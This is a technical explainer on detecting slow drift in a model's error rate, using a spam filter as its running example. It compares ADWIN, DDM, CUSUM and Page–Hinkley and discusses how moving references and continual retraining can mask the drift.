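Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) designed ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* so that users would not have to guess in advance how fast their data would change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and adds one value at each step. It then compares the averages of the older and newer parts of the window for every possible split. If the two averages differ by more than a limit called ε_cut for any split, ADWIN removes old data.

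Let the parts have n₀ and n₁ values, n in total, and define m by 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. The value of m is close to the size of the smaller part when the other is much larger. The practical version of the limit is

ε_cut = √(2σ²L/m) + 2L/(3m), where L = ln(2n/δ)

σ² is the variance of the values in the window, and δ is a confidence setting that the user chooses, often 0.002. The term L corrects for the many splits that ADWIN tests. It grows slowly, from about 16 for a window of 10,000 values to about 21 for a window of a million.

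Suppose the older half of a 20,000-message window has an error rate of 10% and the newer half 11%. ADWIN's limit for the difference between the halves is about 2.7 percentage points, so it keeps the whole window. If each half held a million messages, the limit would be about 0.29 points, and the same difference would trigger a cut.

Bifet and Gavaldà proved two guarantees. They hold for a more cautious limit, √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), which makes no use of the measured variance:

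- If the mean has not changed within the window, the probability that ADWIN cuts the window at a given step is at most δ.
- If the true means of two parts differ by more than 2ε_cut, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN cuts the window down to the newer part or less.

The first guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm only at each individual step. A limit of 0.002 per step would permit one false alarm every 500 steps on average. In practice, false alarms are much rarer because the bound adds up the risks of all the splits as if they never overlapped.

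Testing every split in a long window would take a lot of computation, so Bifet and Gavaldà also built a faster version, ADWIN2, which stores summaries of blocks of data and tests only the splits between blocks. This can delay a cut slightly.

### When ADWIN first notices a slide

Assume a long stable history followed by n drifting steps, and split the window where the drift began. The newer part has an average vn/2 above the older one. Because the older part is so much longer, m is close to n, and the main term of ε_cut is √(2σ²L/n). The first cut comes when the two are equal:

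vn/2 = √(2σ²L/n), so n ≈ (8σ²L/v²)^(1/3)

ADWIN also tests later splits, and the best of them leaves out the first third of the drift, where the error rate has hardly changed. This lowers the factor of 8 to 6.75 and makes the cut about 5% earlier, but for the filter, the second term of ε_cut cancels most of that gain or more.

The length of the history affects this formula only through the logarithm L, so a tenfold longer history adds about 4% to the filter's delay. Drift speed matters much more, since drift that is eight times slower makes the delay four times longer and doubles the accumulated excess error. The delay varies with drift speed to the power −2/3 because the formula balances a gap that grows in proportion to n against noise that shrinks as 1/√n.

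The next table compares the average-path delays for the filter, using δ = 0.002 for ADWIN and the earlier settings for CUSUM. It includes both terms of ε_cut and the length of the older part.

| Drift speed v | Stable messages before the drift | CUSUM, fixed reference | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 3,700 | 6,400 | 5,300 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,000,000 | 3,700 | 11,000 | 5,400 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 | 15,000 | 22,000 | 25,000 |
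| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 24,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 82,000 | 90,000 | 134,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,000,000 | 82,000 | 117,000 | 114,000 |

The three detectors have different false-alarm rates here, so the table is not a fair race. It does show that DDM can be faster than ADWIN if the history is short relative to the drift. Setting the two delay formulas equal gives the history at which they draw level:

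N ≈ (σL²/v)^(2/3)

For the filter, DDM responds sooner than ADWIN when the history is shorter than about 47,000 messages at the fastest drift speed, or about a million at the slowest. DDM makes one comparison per step and needs a rise of only two standard errors, while ADWIN compares thousands of splits and needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms from chance differences. With a longer history, ADWIN responds sooner, because old messages dilute the rise in DDM's average error rate, which delays DDM more than the stricter threshold delays ADWIN.

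The test is guaranteed to detect a change only some time after the alarm is expected. For a drift of 10⁻⁵ after 100,000 stable messages, the cautious version of the test guarantees detection at the stated confidence only after about 11,500 more messages, when the error rate has more than doubled.

ADWIN may never detect a small change. Because m cannot exceed the length of the stable history, ε_cut stays above zero however long the newer part grows after the error rate drifts up and levels off. With 100,000 stable messages, a lasting rise of less than about 0.6 points is not expected to cause a cut. DDM's limit for the same history is 0.28 points. With a million stable messages, ADWIN could detect a rise of about 0.2 points, but it would take a very long time.

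### What ADWIN forgets

ADWIN loses its old baseline when it raises an alarm. According to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*, the algorithm discards all data from before the detected change point. The original procedure is slightly more gradual because it removes the oldest data only until no split exceeds the limit. With a history of 100,000 messages and the filter drifting at 10⁻⁵, it makes the first cut after about 5,300 drifting messages. By message 6,000 of the drift, only about 8,000 of the stable messages are still in the window, and by about message 9,000 none of them are.

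From then on, the window contains nothing but drifting data. Its two halves differ by vn/2, and m is only n/4 because both parts are short. ADWIN keeps trimming the window to about the length at which this difference equals the limit:

n ≈ (32σ²L/v²)^(1/3)

This agrees with Bifet and Gavaldà's result that under steady drift at rate v, ADWIN's window settles at a length proportional to v^(−2/3). For the filter, the window settles at roughly 9,000 messages, then lengthens slowly as the error rate rises, because a higher error rate brings more noise. The window's average lags the current error rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

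This behaviour is sensible if ADWIN is used to keep an estimate up to date, because old messages would only make the estimate lag further. ADWIN was built partly for that purpose, and Bifet and Gavaldà also used it inside a naïve Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, to keep the classifier's estimates current.

An operator cannot tell from ADWIN's window how far the filter has declined overall. When the error rate reaches 25%, the window suggests that normal is about 20% and holds no record of the original 10%. ADWIN keeps cutting the window as the drift continues, so the operator sees repeated alarms, each apparently about a modest change. If each alarm triggers a routine adjustment and nobody adds up the changes, the total decline can go unnoticed even though the detector works as designed. Storing the original error rate separately would prevent this.

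A false alarm during a very slow drift can do similar damage by deleting the stable part of the record before the drift is large enough to detect. ADWIN must then find the drift by comparing one stretch of drifting data with another, which takes a window about 1.6 times as long as the first-cut formula gives for the same noise and L.

### The 2007 comparison

Bifet and Gavaldà tested DDM and ADWIN on random streams of 0s and 1s with an error rate of 20% that rose steadily over the last 1,000 samples. They adjusted ADWIN's confidence setting to give both methods the same false positive rate, then varied the stream length and drift speed. The published conference paper is a shortened version, according to UPC's *Publications*, a list kept by Gavaldà, so the full comparison may be only in the longer manuscript.

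At a drift speed of 4 × 10⁻⁴, the error rate rose from 20% to 60%. The results below appear next to the delays the dilution formula gives for DDM with σ = 0.4.

| Length of stream | Slides caught by DDM | DDM's delay by the formula | Slides caught by ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 360 steps | 95% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 620 steps | 87% |
| 100,000 | 8% | 1,120 steps | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 2,000 steps | 83% |

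The slide lasted 1,000 steps, so DDM should have caught it in the two shorter streams and missed it in the two longer ones, which is close to what happened. In the shortest stream, the stable history was only 1,000 steps, and solving the alarm rule directly gives 440 steps instead of the formula's 360, still well within the slide. The version of the formula with a 6 makes the same four predictions, so the reason to prefer the 4 is the alarm rule rather than this experiment.

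The formula doesn't explain the 16% of slides that DDM missed in streams of 10,000. Some of these misses probably result from the stored minimum. Suppose the error rate was 18.5% in the first 1,000 samples, by ordinary chance, and 20% from then until the slide. DDM would keep the minimum from that early stretch, when its standard error was still 1.2 points, and the alarm level would be 22.2%. The slide would need about 980 steps to reach that level, which is nearly its whole length, so slightly unfavorable samples would make DDM miss it.

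For ADWIN, the prediction depends on L, and therefore on the confidence setting used to match the false positives. For L between 10 and 20, which covers most reasonable settings, the formula predicts a first cut after 430 to 540 steps, regardless of the stream's length. ADWIN's detection rate did stay high, even with a history a thousand times longer. But the predicted cut comes about halfway through the drift, which leaves time to detect it even if noise delays the cut. The formula therefore predicts a detection rate of nearly 100% and doesn't explain why ADWIN missed 5% to 17% of the drifts. Some of these misses might be due to how the test treated streams with an earlier false alarm.

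For the same values of L, DDM and ADWIN should perform equally well at a stable history of somewhere between about 2,200 and 5,400 steps. In the experiment, DDM did slightly better than ADWIN with a history of 1,000 steps and slightly worse with 9,000.

At the lower speed of 10⁻⁴, the error rate rose only from 20% to 30%, and ADWIN's detection rate in the longest streams fell to 15%. According to the formula, ADWIN would first cut its window after about 1,090 to 1,370 steps, just after the drift and the stream had ended. If the stream had continued with the error rate at 30%, ADWIN would probably have cut the window within several hundred more steps.

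Most of DDM's misses at the higher speed also seem to have happened because the stream ended shortly before DDM would have raised an alarm. If the error rate had stayed at 60%, DDM would have needed about 130 more steps to raise an alarm in the 100,000-step streams and about 1,500 more in the million-step streams.

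## How soon could any test notice slow drift?

If the spam filter's error rate climbs by one percentage point every thousand messages, a test that uses only the record of errors needs roughly 2,700 messages to detect the change. CUSUM with typical settings took 3,700. Better design can bring the delay down to about 2,700, but going much lower means accepting more false alarms.

### How evidence of a change adds up

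If the mean of a stream has shifted by δ and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, each observation supplies, on average, δ²/(2σ²) units of evidence against "no change". This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Evidence from independent observations adds up, so the expected total is the sum of the squared shifts divided by 2σ².

This total limits how soon any test can notice the drift. A test that almost always raises an alarm on data containing E units of evidence must also raise a false alarm with a probability of at least about e^(−E), because noise alone produces similar data about that often. To keep the false-alarm probability down to a, the test must wait for about ln(1/a) units, which is 3.5 units for a = 0.03.

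An error rate of 11% instead of 10% supplies only 0.00056 units per message, so an abrupt jump of that size takes about 6,300 messages to notice. In a steady slide, the shift after i messages is vi, and the total after t messages is

v²(1² + 2² + … + t²)/(2σ²) ≈ v²t³/(6σ²)

Setting this equal to ln(1/a) gives

t ≈ (6σ² ln(1/a)/v²)^(1/3)

The first half of the wait supplies only an eighth of the evidence. With σ² = 0.09 and a = 0.03, the formula gives these values for the filter:

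| Drift speed v | Messages needed | Error rate by then | Accumulated excess errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2,700 | 12.7% | 36 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12,400 | 11.2% | 77 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 57,000 | 10.6% | 165 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. A test given the drift's start time and speed, which real tests lack, would detect it about 78% of the time by the stated number of messages. It would reach 50% detection about a fifth sooner and 95% about a fifth later.

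### Slower drift does more damage before detection

As the drift rate v falls, the detection delay t grows as v^(−2/3), so drift that is ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to notice. The shift at detection, vt, shrinks as v^(1/3), while the accumulated excess error, vt²/2, grows as v^(−1/3). Each tenfold slowdown roughly halves the shift at detection and doubles the number of extra errors.

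The number of extra errors grows because a longer wait also brings more noise. Chance typically adds or removes 15 errors over 2,700 messages and 72 over 57,000. In every row of the table, the drift has caused about 2.3 times as many extra errors as chance typically would.

ADWIN's delay follows the same −2/3 power, with a larger constant. At v = 10⁻⁹ and a threshold of 200, noise would probably set off CUSUM without a tolerance before the drift did. Its false-alarm run length is only about 450,000 messages, while its average-path delay is about 630,000. That delay grows only as v^(−1/2) and is shorter than the 1.2 million messages given by the evidence formula.

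### A limit for changes that keep moving

The classical limit on detection delay, |log α| / D, assumes that the stream jumps to a new distribution and stays there. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the limit to a distribution that keeps changing. Here g(n) is the total evidence after n steps. As the false-alarm rate α falls, no test's worst-case average delay can be much shorter than the time g(n) takes to reach |log α|, even if the test is designed with exact knowledge of how the drift will unfold.

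The formula can be misleading at ordinary settings. For the filter's CUSUM, which has a run length of 450,000 messages, it gives a "limit" of 19,000 messages at v = 10⁻⁶, but CUSUM's average path reaches the threshold after 15,000. The discrepancy arises because the theorem's proof uses the chance of a false alarm within a window of M steps, which is at most Mα for some window. The factor M stops mattering only when false alarms are extremely rare.

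A fairer choice of a is the chance of a false alarm during the delay itself, which is about 3% over 12,400 messages for this CUSUM. Matching a this way at each speed gives limits of about 3,000, 12,500 and 49,000 messages, compared with CUSUM's 3,700, 15,000 and 82,000. CUSUM has the most room for improvement at the slowest speed, though noise makes many of its real alarms come earlier, which narrows the gap.

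Liang and colleagues also built a version of CUSUM that reaches their limit as false alarms become rarer. It can't keep a single running total, because the weight of each observation depends on when the drift is assumed to have begun. In one of their examples, the mean grows exponentially and the first three observations are 1, 0 and 10. When the third arrives, the most likely starting point moves from the second observation back to the first. The test therefore stores a window of recent data and recalculates the evidence for every possible start within it.

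The window has to be longer than the delay. For the filter's slowest slide, that means storing more than 57,000 messages. In simulations of a change that slowly faded, windows shorter than the delay performed noticeably worse.

*Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) covers the harder case in which the course of the drift is unknown. It notes that the false-alarm probability doesn't depend on that course, so an operator can at least set the false-alarm level without predicting the drift.

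Some tests are built for a particular shape of change. *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025) develops one for a linear change in curves that are only partly observed. For a stream of single numbers, tailoring the test to the shape saves little time. The best test for a steady drift gives later observations more weight, but simply adding up the excess from the right starting point takes only 10% longer to detect it.

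### Finding when the slide began

After an alarm, the operator may want to retrain the filter on messages sent since the drift began. Vogt and Dette (2015), in *Detecting gradual changes in locally stationary processes*, estimate when a drift began by testing longer and longer stretches of the record for more variation than chance would produce.

Their dating error shrinks as T^(−1/(2κ)), apart from a slowly growing factor, where T is the number of observations and κ measures how smoothly the change sets in. For the mean of a stream, κ is 1 for a jump and 2 for a steady slide. Halving the dating error therefore takes four times as many observations of the same period for a jump, 16 times as many for a steady slide, and 64 times as many for a drift that starts even more gently, growing with the square of time.

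### Late is not the same as never

A test with a known, fixed reference and no tolerance eventually catches lasting drift. Suppose the filter's error rate drifts from 10% to 10.1% and stays there. Each message adds less than six millionths of a unit of evidence, so the total takes about 630,000 messages to reach 3.5 units. By then the filter has made about 630 extra errors.

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves that, for bounded data, a test can detect any fixed rise in the mean with a delay that grows only as the logarithm of the required run length. The delay is longer for smaller rises. In simulations with heavy-tailed noise, *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) found that the delay for small shifts fitted the expected pattern of one over the shift squared. Those simulations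 counted a change as undetected if no alarm came within 1,500 steps of it, so some of the "undetected" changes may have been late detections.

### Ignoring small changes on purpose

A test that eventually detects every change will also detect changes too small to matter. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, points out that with enough data, a monitor can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which would rarely justify retraining. Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, add that real processes never stay perfectly constant, so a test for any change at all will eventually raise an alarm.

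Bastian and colleagues illustrated this with 50 hours of blood glucose readings from a volunteer with type 1 diabetes, whose insulin pump adjusted itself. They used 100 overnight readings as the reference. Four standard monitoring methods all raised alarms before any reading had left the normal range of 4 to 12 mmol/L. Their own method, set to ignore shifts of up to 4 mmol/L, raised no alarms.

These "relevant change" tests check whether the mean has moved more than a chosen distance Δ from its original value. Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2020), in *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?*, developed one for smoothly changing means in data already collected. Their statistical reason for ignoring small drift is that refitting a model to recent data increases its variance, which can outweigh the reduction in bias.

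Under steady drift, Δ adds Δ/v to the delay, just as CUSUM's tolerance adds k/v. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) gives a lower bound on delay for the general case in which "normal" covers a class of distributions. Only the evidence against the closest member of the class counts, and the same is true for an agent that checks its observations against a set of models.

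The choice of Δ should depend on how much harm errors do, because drift that levels off below Δ may keep causing errors without triggering an alarm. The same is true of drift below CUSUM's tolerance.

### When the normal error rate is only an estimate

The operator rarely knows the filter's normal error rate exactly. An estimate from N messages is typically off by σ/√N, which is 0.3 percentage points for N = 10,000. If the estimate is 0.3 points too low and the test treats it as exact, a steady stream will appear to contain 3.5 units of evidence of drift after 70,000 messages.

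A test can allow for this uncertainty, but it then has less evidence to work with. For a steady slide that follows N stable messages, the total falls to

(v²t³/(6σ²)) × (1 − 3t/(4(N + t)))

With no stable history at all, only a quarter of the evidence remains, and the delay is 1.6 times as long:

| Drift speed v | Known reference | N = 100,000 | N = 10,000 | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,800 | 4,200 |
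| 10⁻⁶ | 12,400 | 12,700 | 15,100 | 19,600 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 57,000 | 64,000 | 83,000 | 91,000 |

A long record from before the drift can make uncertainty about the starting mean unimportant. *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (2016) recalculated how many years of monthly data researchers would need to detect trends in several geophysical records. Earlier estimates had assumed that the starting mean was known. The paper instead assumed an unknown mean and 30 years of prior data, and got broadly similar answers.

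Uncertainty in the reference does more harm if the drift levels off. After a lasting rise of Δ, the total evidence can never exceed NΔ²/(2σ²), however many new messages arrive, because they don't make the estimate of the old rate more precise. The rise must be at least 2.65σ/√N to supply 3.5 units of evidence, which is 0.8 percentage points for N = 10,000 and 0.25 for N = 100,000. For the longer history, DDM's limit of 0.28 points is already close to this minimum, while ADWIN's is about 0.6. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) finds the same dependence on 1/√N in a test for changes in a whole distribution.

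The limit is also part of the reason Page–Hinkley failed when the error rate climbed from 10% to 11% over the first ten thousand messages and stayed there. The climb began with the first message, so it held the only data on the old rate, and no test could ever gather more than 1.9 units of evidence. Even the best test would catch such a drift only about half the time.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* proves a similar result for abrupt changes. It covers tests that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the normal rate is. Suppose that limit is 3% and the filter's error rate jumps from 10% to 11% after 1,000 messages. By the theorem, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most 35%. Even with more messages before the jump, such a test might never raise an alarm, so its average delay is infinite.

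The same work shows how much estimating the reference can delay detection. In a simulated jump from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations, the classical formula, which assumes a known reference, predicted a delay of 132 steps. Allowing for the limited history raised the prediction to 245, and the detector's median delay was 314.

### Drift that ends too soon

Drift that reverses may also supply too little evidence, even if the reference is exact. Suppose the filter's error rate climbs from 10% to 11% over a thousand messages and returns to 10% over the next thousand. The episode causes ten extra errors and supplies 0.37 units of evidence. A test with a 3% false-alarm probability would have at most about a 15% chance of detecting it. If the error rate rose and fell at the same speed, it would have to peak at about 12.1% to supply 3.5 units.

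Liang and colleagues identify how slowly a change must fade for their limit to apply. If the evidence per step shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total grows only as the logarithm of time, and their condition fails. For the filter, this would happen if the excess error rate faded as 1/√n. If the excess fades faster, the total evidence never passes a fixed ceiling, so waiting longer eventually stops helping.

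They also applied their method to COVID-19 cases in three US areas, starting in June 2021 with a reference estimated from the previous 20 days. Because waves of infection subside, the model did not meet their condition, but they expected the test to respond while cases were still rising. The test crossed its threshold around late July in all three areas. Nobody knows exactly when the wave began, so the detection delay is unknown.

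### Slow fluctuation that looks like drift

All these figures assume that the noise in one observation is independent of the noise in the next. A spam campaign can break that assumption by causing a run of errors. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) found that detecting an environmental trend takes more years of data when the noise is more variable or more autocorrelated, with each value closer to the one before.

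*The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) corrects for noise in which each value depends directly only on the previous one. An autocorrelation of C between neighbouring values multiplies the effective length of a long record by about (1 − C)/(1 + C). At C = 0.5, three messages carry about as much information as one independent message. The filter's delay would then be about 1.4 times as long, or about 2.7 times as long at C = 0.9.

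Detecting slow drift takes even longer if the normal error rate itself wanders. Suppose it moves up or down at random by about 0.01 percentage points per message. After 10,000 messages it will typically have moved a full percentage point, as far as a steady slide at v = 10⁻⁶ would take it. A test would need at least 70,000 messages to tell the slide from the wandering, even if it were given the true error rate at every moment. With a stable normal rate, the figure is 12,400.

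Cohn and Lins (2005) describe this difficulty in records of river flow and air temperature. Researchers seldom disagree about the size of an observed trend, but its statistical significance depends on what they assume about the process behind the data. A short record may not show which assumption is right. If the filter's error rate rises and falls with the shopping season, three months of rising errors can look like the start of a lasting increase. Records from earlier years could show the difference, as could knowing what kind of mail the filter is getting wrong.

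## How does recalibrating a model hide the drift?

If a detector's reference comes from recent data, a slow enough drift may never set off an alarm, because the reference moves with the error rate. Retraining the model can also prevent an alarm, by bringing errors back down before the evidence reaches the threshold. Retraining is usually less harmful. A retrained spam filter makes fewer mistakes, but if only the reference is updated, the filter makes as many mistakes as before and the detector treats them as normal.

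### A reference that keeps up with the drift

Suppose the reference is an exponential moving average with memory length τ, which moves 1/τ of the way towards the latest result after each message. If the error rate climbs by v per message, the average eventually climbs at the same speed but trails the error rate by vτ. A plain average of the last τ messages trails by about half as much, because its data are τ/2 messages old on average.

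With this average as CUSUM's reference, the excess settles at vτ, so the total changes by vτ − k per message on average. If vτ is smaller than k, the total tends to fall no matter how far the error rate climbs.

The Page–Hinkley test usually compares new data with the average of all the data so far. As the data drift, the gap between the two keeps growing and the alarm comes late. If the average has a fixed memory length instead, the gap stops growing.

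The next table applies the rule to the filter, with k = 0.005, h = 50 and a memory of 10,000 messages. It assumes a long stable history and follows the average path without noise.

| Drift speed v | Largest gap, vτ | Alarm with a fixed reference | Alarm with the moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 points | 3,700 messages | 3,900 messages |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 point | 15,000 messages | 25,000 messages |
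| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 points | 82,000 messages | Never |

Drift moves the average path toward an alarm only if it is faster than k/τ, which here is one percentage point per 20,000 messages. At the slowest speed in the table, the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% over a million messages. The filter makes 50,000 extra errors in that time, and the average path never gets any closer to an alarm.

Noise does produce alarms now and then, but they say very little about the drift. Tang (2011), in *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes*, gives an approximate formula linking CUSUM's threshold and tolerance to its false-alarm run length. For a stream with a noise of 1, solving it for the run length gives

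(e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 1 − 2.332k) / (2k²)

With k = 0.5 and h = 12, the average time between alarms is about 1.04 million steps when nothing changes. Suppose instead that the mean climbs by 0.00001 standard deviations per step, and the detector uses a moving reference with a memory of 1,000 steps. The reference then trails the mean by 0.01 standard deviations. This has the same effect as lowering the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.49, and it shortens the average time between alarms to about 0.84 million steps. After a million steps, the mean has moved by ten standard deviations, but the chance of at least one alarm is about 70%, compared with 62% if nothing had changed.

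With a fixed reference, the same test would raise an alarm within about 50,000 steps, and noise would usually bring it well before that. (The figures for the moving reference ignore its own small random movements, which affect the steady and drifting streams about equally.)

An operator who plotted the reference itself would still see the whole upward drift. Each surprise moves the reference by 1/τ of its size, so the surprises sum to τ times the distance the reference has moved. In this example, they add up to about 10,000 over the million steps, while the tolerance subtracts 500,000.

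Resetting the reference on a schedule hides drift in much the same way. Suppose the filter handles 10,000 messages a month, and on the first of each month the operator sets the reference to the previous month's error rate. At a drift speed of 10⁻⁷, the gap between the current error rate and the reference grows from 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points over the month, then drops back at the next reset. It stays well below the tolerance of half a point. If the operator had left the reference alone, the detector would have raised an alarm after about eight months.

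### Forecast recovery in industrial statistics

Quality engineers ran into this problem because factory measurements are often correlated, with each one close to the one before. To deal with this, they commonly forecast the next measurement and monitor the forecast errors instead of the raw data. After the process changes, the forecasts start to adjust to it and the errors shrink. *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts* (Dyer, Adams and Conerly, 2002) examines this effect, called forecast recovery.

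In the simplest case, the model predicts that a fraction φ of the last deviation from normal will persist. If the process jumps by c, the first forecast misses by c. Later forecasts use measurements that already include the jump, so on average they miss by only (1 − φ)c, which is 5% of the jump when φ = 0.95.

Dyer and colleagues simulated jumps of one standard deviation, with 10,000 runs for each forecasting model. They set every chart to average 300 steps between false alarms. The "individuals" chart is a Shewhart chart, which tests each error separately. The third chart combines the individuals chart with the EWMA.

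| Forecasting model | Part of the jump left in the errors | Individuals chart | EWMA chart | Combined chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.475 | 53% from the second step | 119 steps | 21 steps | 29 steps |
| φ = 0.95 | 5% from the second step | 290 steps | 194 steps | 242 steps |
| φ = 0.95, with a correction for the last forecast error | Falls slowly from 95% to 50% | 115 steps | 15 steps | 21 steps |

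With φ = 0.95, the individuals chart took 290 steps to raise an alarm after the jump, barely fewer than the 300 it would have taken without one. The EWMA chart was most likely to detect the jump on the first step after it, when it raised an alarm in 7% of runs. Six more steps brought the total to only 11%.

Tang calls this a "limited window" for catching a change. One model in the thesis is a forecast whose errors shrink by 10% at each step, like those of a moving average with a memory of ten steps. Tang used an EWMA chart set to average 400 steps between false alarms. For a jump of half a standard deviation, the alarm took 348 steps with this forecast and 26 steps with one that did not recover. For a jump of one standard deviation, it took 225 and 9 steps. At four standard deviations, it took about two steps with either forecast, because the first error was large enough to trigger an alarm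 before the recovering forecast caught up.

Slow drift never produces a large first error, and the errors it does produce depend on the kind of forecast. If the forecast carries over a fixed 95% of the last deviation, the errors grow at 5% of the drift's real speed, and a chart eventually raises an alarm. If the forecast is a moving average, the errors settle at vτ, and the chart may never raise an alarm.

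### When the classifier keeps learning

Machine-learning models that keep learning show a similar recovery. Minato and colleagues studied it in an adaptive random forest, a group of ten decision trees that vote on each answer. Each tree keeps learning from new labelled examples and has its own ADWIN detector, which can trigger its replacement with a newer tree. A separate monitor tracked the errors of the whole forest, as an operator's alarm system would.

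One experiment tested how the forest removed the signal by replaying streams after an abrupt change with parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors. The first replacement tree accounted for 0.71% and later replacements for 0.56%, though these shares depend somewhat on the order in which the parts were switched back on.

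Even so, replacing trees made changes much harder to detect. After a jump of 33 percentage points in the error rate, a CUSUM monitor with a threshold of 50 caught 49 of 100 changes when the forest could not replace any trees, 18 when the forest could make one replacement, and none when the forest worked normally. A small loss of evidence can prevent detection when the total would otherwise only just reach the threshold.

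Larger jumps could be harder to catch than smaller ones. With a threshold of 25, CUSUM caught no jumps below 11 points, 92% of those near 33 points, and 4% of those at 50 points. A larger jump causes more errors per step, but the forest recovers from it faster. Total evidence peaked at about 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points and fell to 19 for those of 50 points.

Minato and colleagues then ran 1,080 tests on simulated financial data. Page–Hinkley caught 932 of the changes with a single Hoeffding tree, a simpler model that cannot discard outdated knowledge, but none with the adaptive forest. EDDM caught 882 with the single tree and none with the forest. Page–Hinkley also caught none with a second type of adaptive ensemble.

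ADWIN still caught 1,063 of the 1,080 changes with the adaptive forest. A short burst of errors can shift its recent average enough to trigger an alarm, even if the burst ends before Page–Hinkley's total reaches the threshold. ADWIN missed more than half of the abrupt jumps above 35 points under the default settings of the River software, which checks the forest's internal detectors at every step but an external ADWIN only every 32 steps. When River checked both at every step, ADWIN missed fewer than 5% of jumps above 30 points.

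Switching off the forest's adaptation also restored detection. Page–Hinkley caught 913 changes with a static forest, which has no internal detectors and never replaces its trees. But the static forest was less accurate. After the most severe synthetic shift, it was right about 74.5% of the time, compared with about 98.5% for the adaptive forest.

### What the forest experiments say about slow drift

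Most of this evidence concerns sudden changes. The replay experiments and the tests of different thresholds all used abrupt jumps, and Minato and colleagues list the focus on abrupt transitions as a limitation. The financial data nominally changed over 100 to 1,000 steps, but the errors must have risen much faster, because Page–Hinkley needed at least 15 errors to reach its threshold and its alarms with the single tree came only about 23 steps after the change began.

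Results were different on INSECTS, a set of real sensor recordings of insects. On a stream with a single gradual transition, Page–Hinkley raised 7 alarms with a single tree and 86 with the adaptive forest, so the forest caused many false alarms instead of suppressing true ones. ADWIN did little better. Minato and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the stream's normal error rate, which was between 16% and 26% on these recordings. Chance runs of errors made the forest replace trees too early, and the untrained replacements then made more errors, which triggered drift alarms.

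That comparison uses one fixed recording, so it is weak evidence about gradual drift in general. The study also left out the INSECTS stream with purely incremental drift, because it has no definite change points to score alarms against. Of the INSECTS streams, that one is most like the slow drift of the spam filter.

The argument that continual learning hides slow drift therefore depends more on arithmetic than on these experiments. Suppose a learning model is effectively τ messages out of date, and its error rate rises by v for each message of delay. Its excess error then settles at about vτ. With v = 10⁻⁷ and τ = 10,000, the excess is 0.1 percentage points. ADWIN, too, would probably miss such a small, constant excess, since there is no burst of errors. With 100,000 stable messages in its window, it would need a lasting rise of about 0.6 points to detect a change.

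### When retraining removes the harm too

An operator might reply that the alarm should stay silent when the model is working well. Over a million messages at v = 10⁻⁷, the retrained filter makes about 1,000 extra errors, while the filter that is never retrained makes 50,000. If the alarm is meant to report misfiled mail, there is little to report.

This reply is largely right when the updates use correct, recent labels and the whole model can change. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. A digital twin is a computer model kept synchronized with a physical system, in this case a simulated process that builds metal parts layer by layer. The material's properties changed gradually. Detecting the drift and updating the model improved control of the process and reduced violations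 of its limits, compared with the other approaches tested.

Chen and colleagues also argue for moving the reference. They say that a continuously running system cannot stop while someone collects new "normal" data, and that a detector tied to old data becomes anchored to outdated concepts. After a successful update, the old model's behaviour is indeed a poor standard for judging whether the new one has started to fail. They want the detector to reset after each adaptation, and they test whether an update improves predictions before using it. As with ADWIN's cuts, though, a series of resets leaves no record of the total drift.

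Retraining is riskier when correct labels are missing. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that update themselves using only unlabelled inputs, for example by adjusting until their predictions become more confident. This often helps at first, but under severe shifts or after long adaptation a model's accuracy can fall almost to zero, often without visible warning. A spam filter that adapted this way could report higher confidence while misclassifying more email.

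Schirmer and colleagues therefore compare the average error across the whole sequence of adapted models with the original model's average error. This reference stays fixed while the model changes, but averaging over the whole record dilutes slow drift, as it does in DDM. Without labels, the method also has to estimate errors from the model's uncertainty. It uses old labelled data to readjust the cut-off between "certain" and "uncertain" for each new version, and its guarantee depends on that cut-off still separating good answers from bad ones reasonably well.

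### Clinical models that correct only their outputs

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate risks such as a patient's chance of dying after an operation. These estimates go out of date as patients and treatments change. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the example of EuroSCORE, a heart surgery risk model that quickly became outdated as patients' outcomes improved. Its successor appeared about 13 years after the original. QRISK, another clinical risk model, is updated every year.

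Regular updates shorten the lag but don't remove it. Jenkins and colleagues note that if an outcome becomes steadily more common during five years of data collection, the resulting model matches the middle of that period. It is already two and a half years behind when it comes into use. A simple moving average has the same half-window lag.

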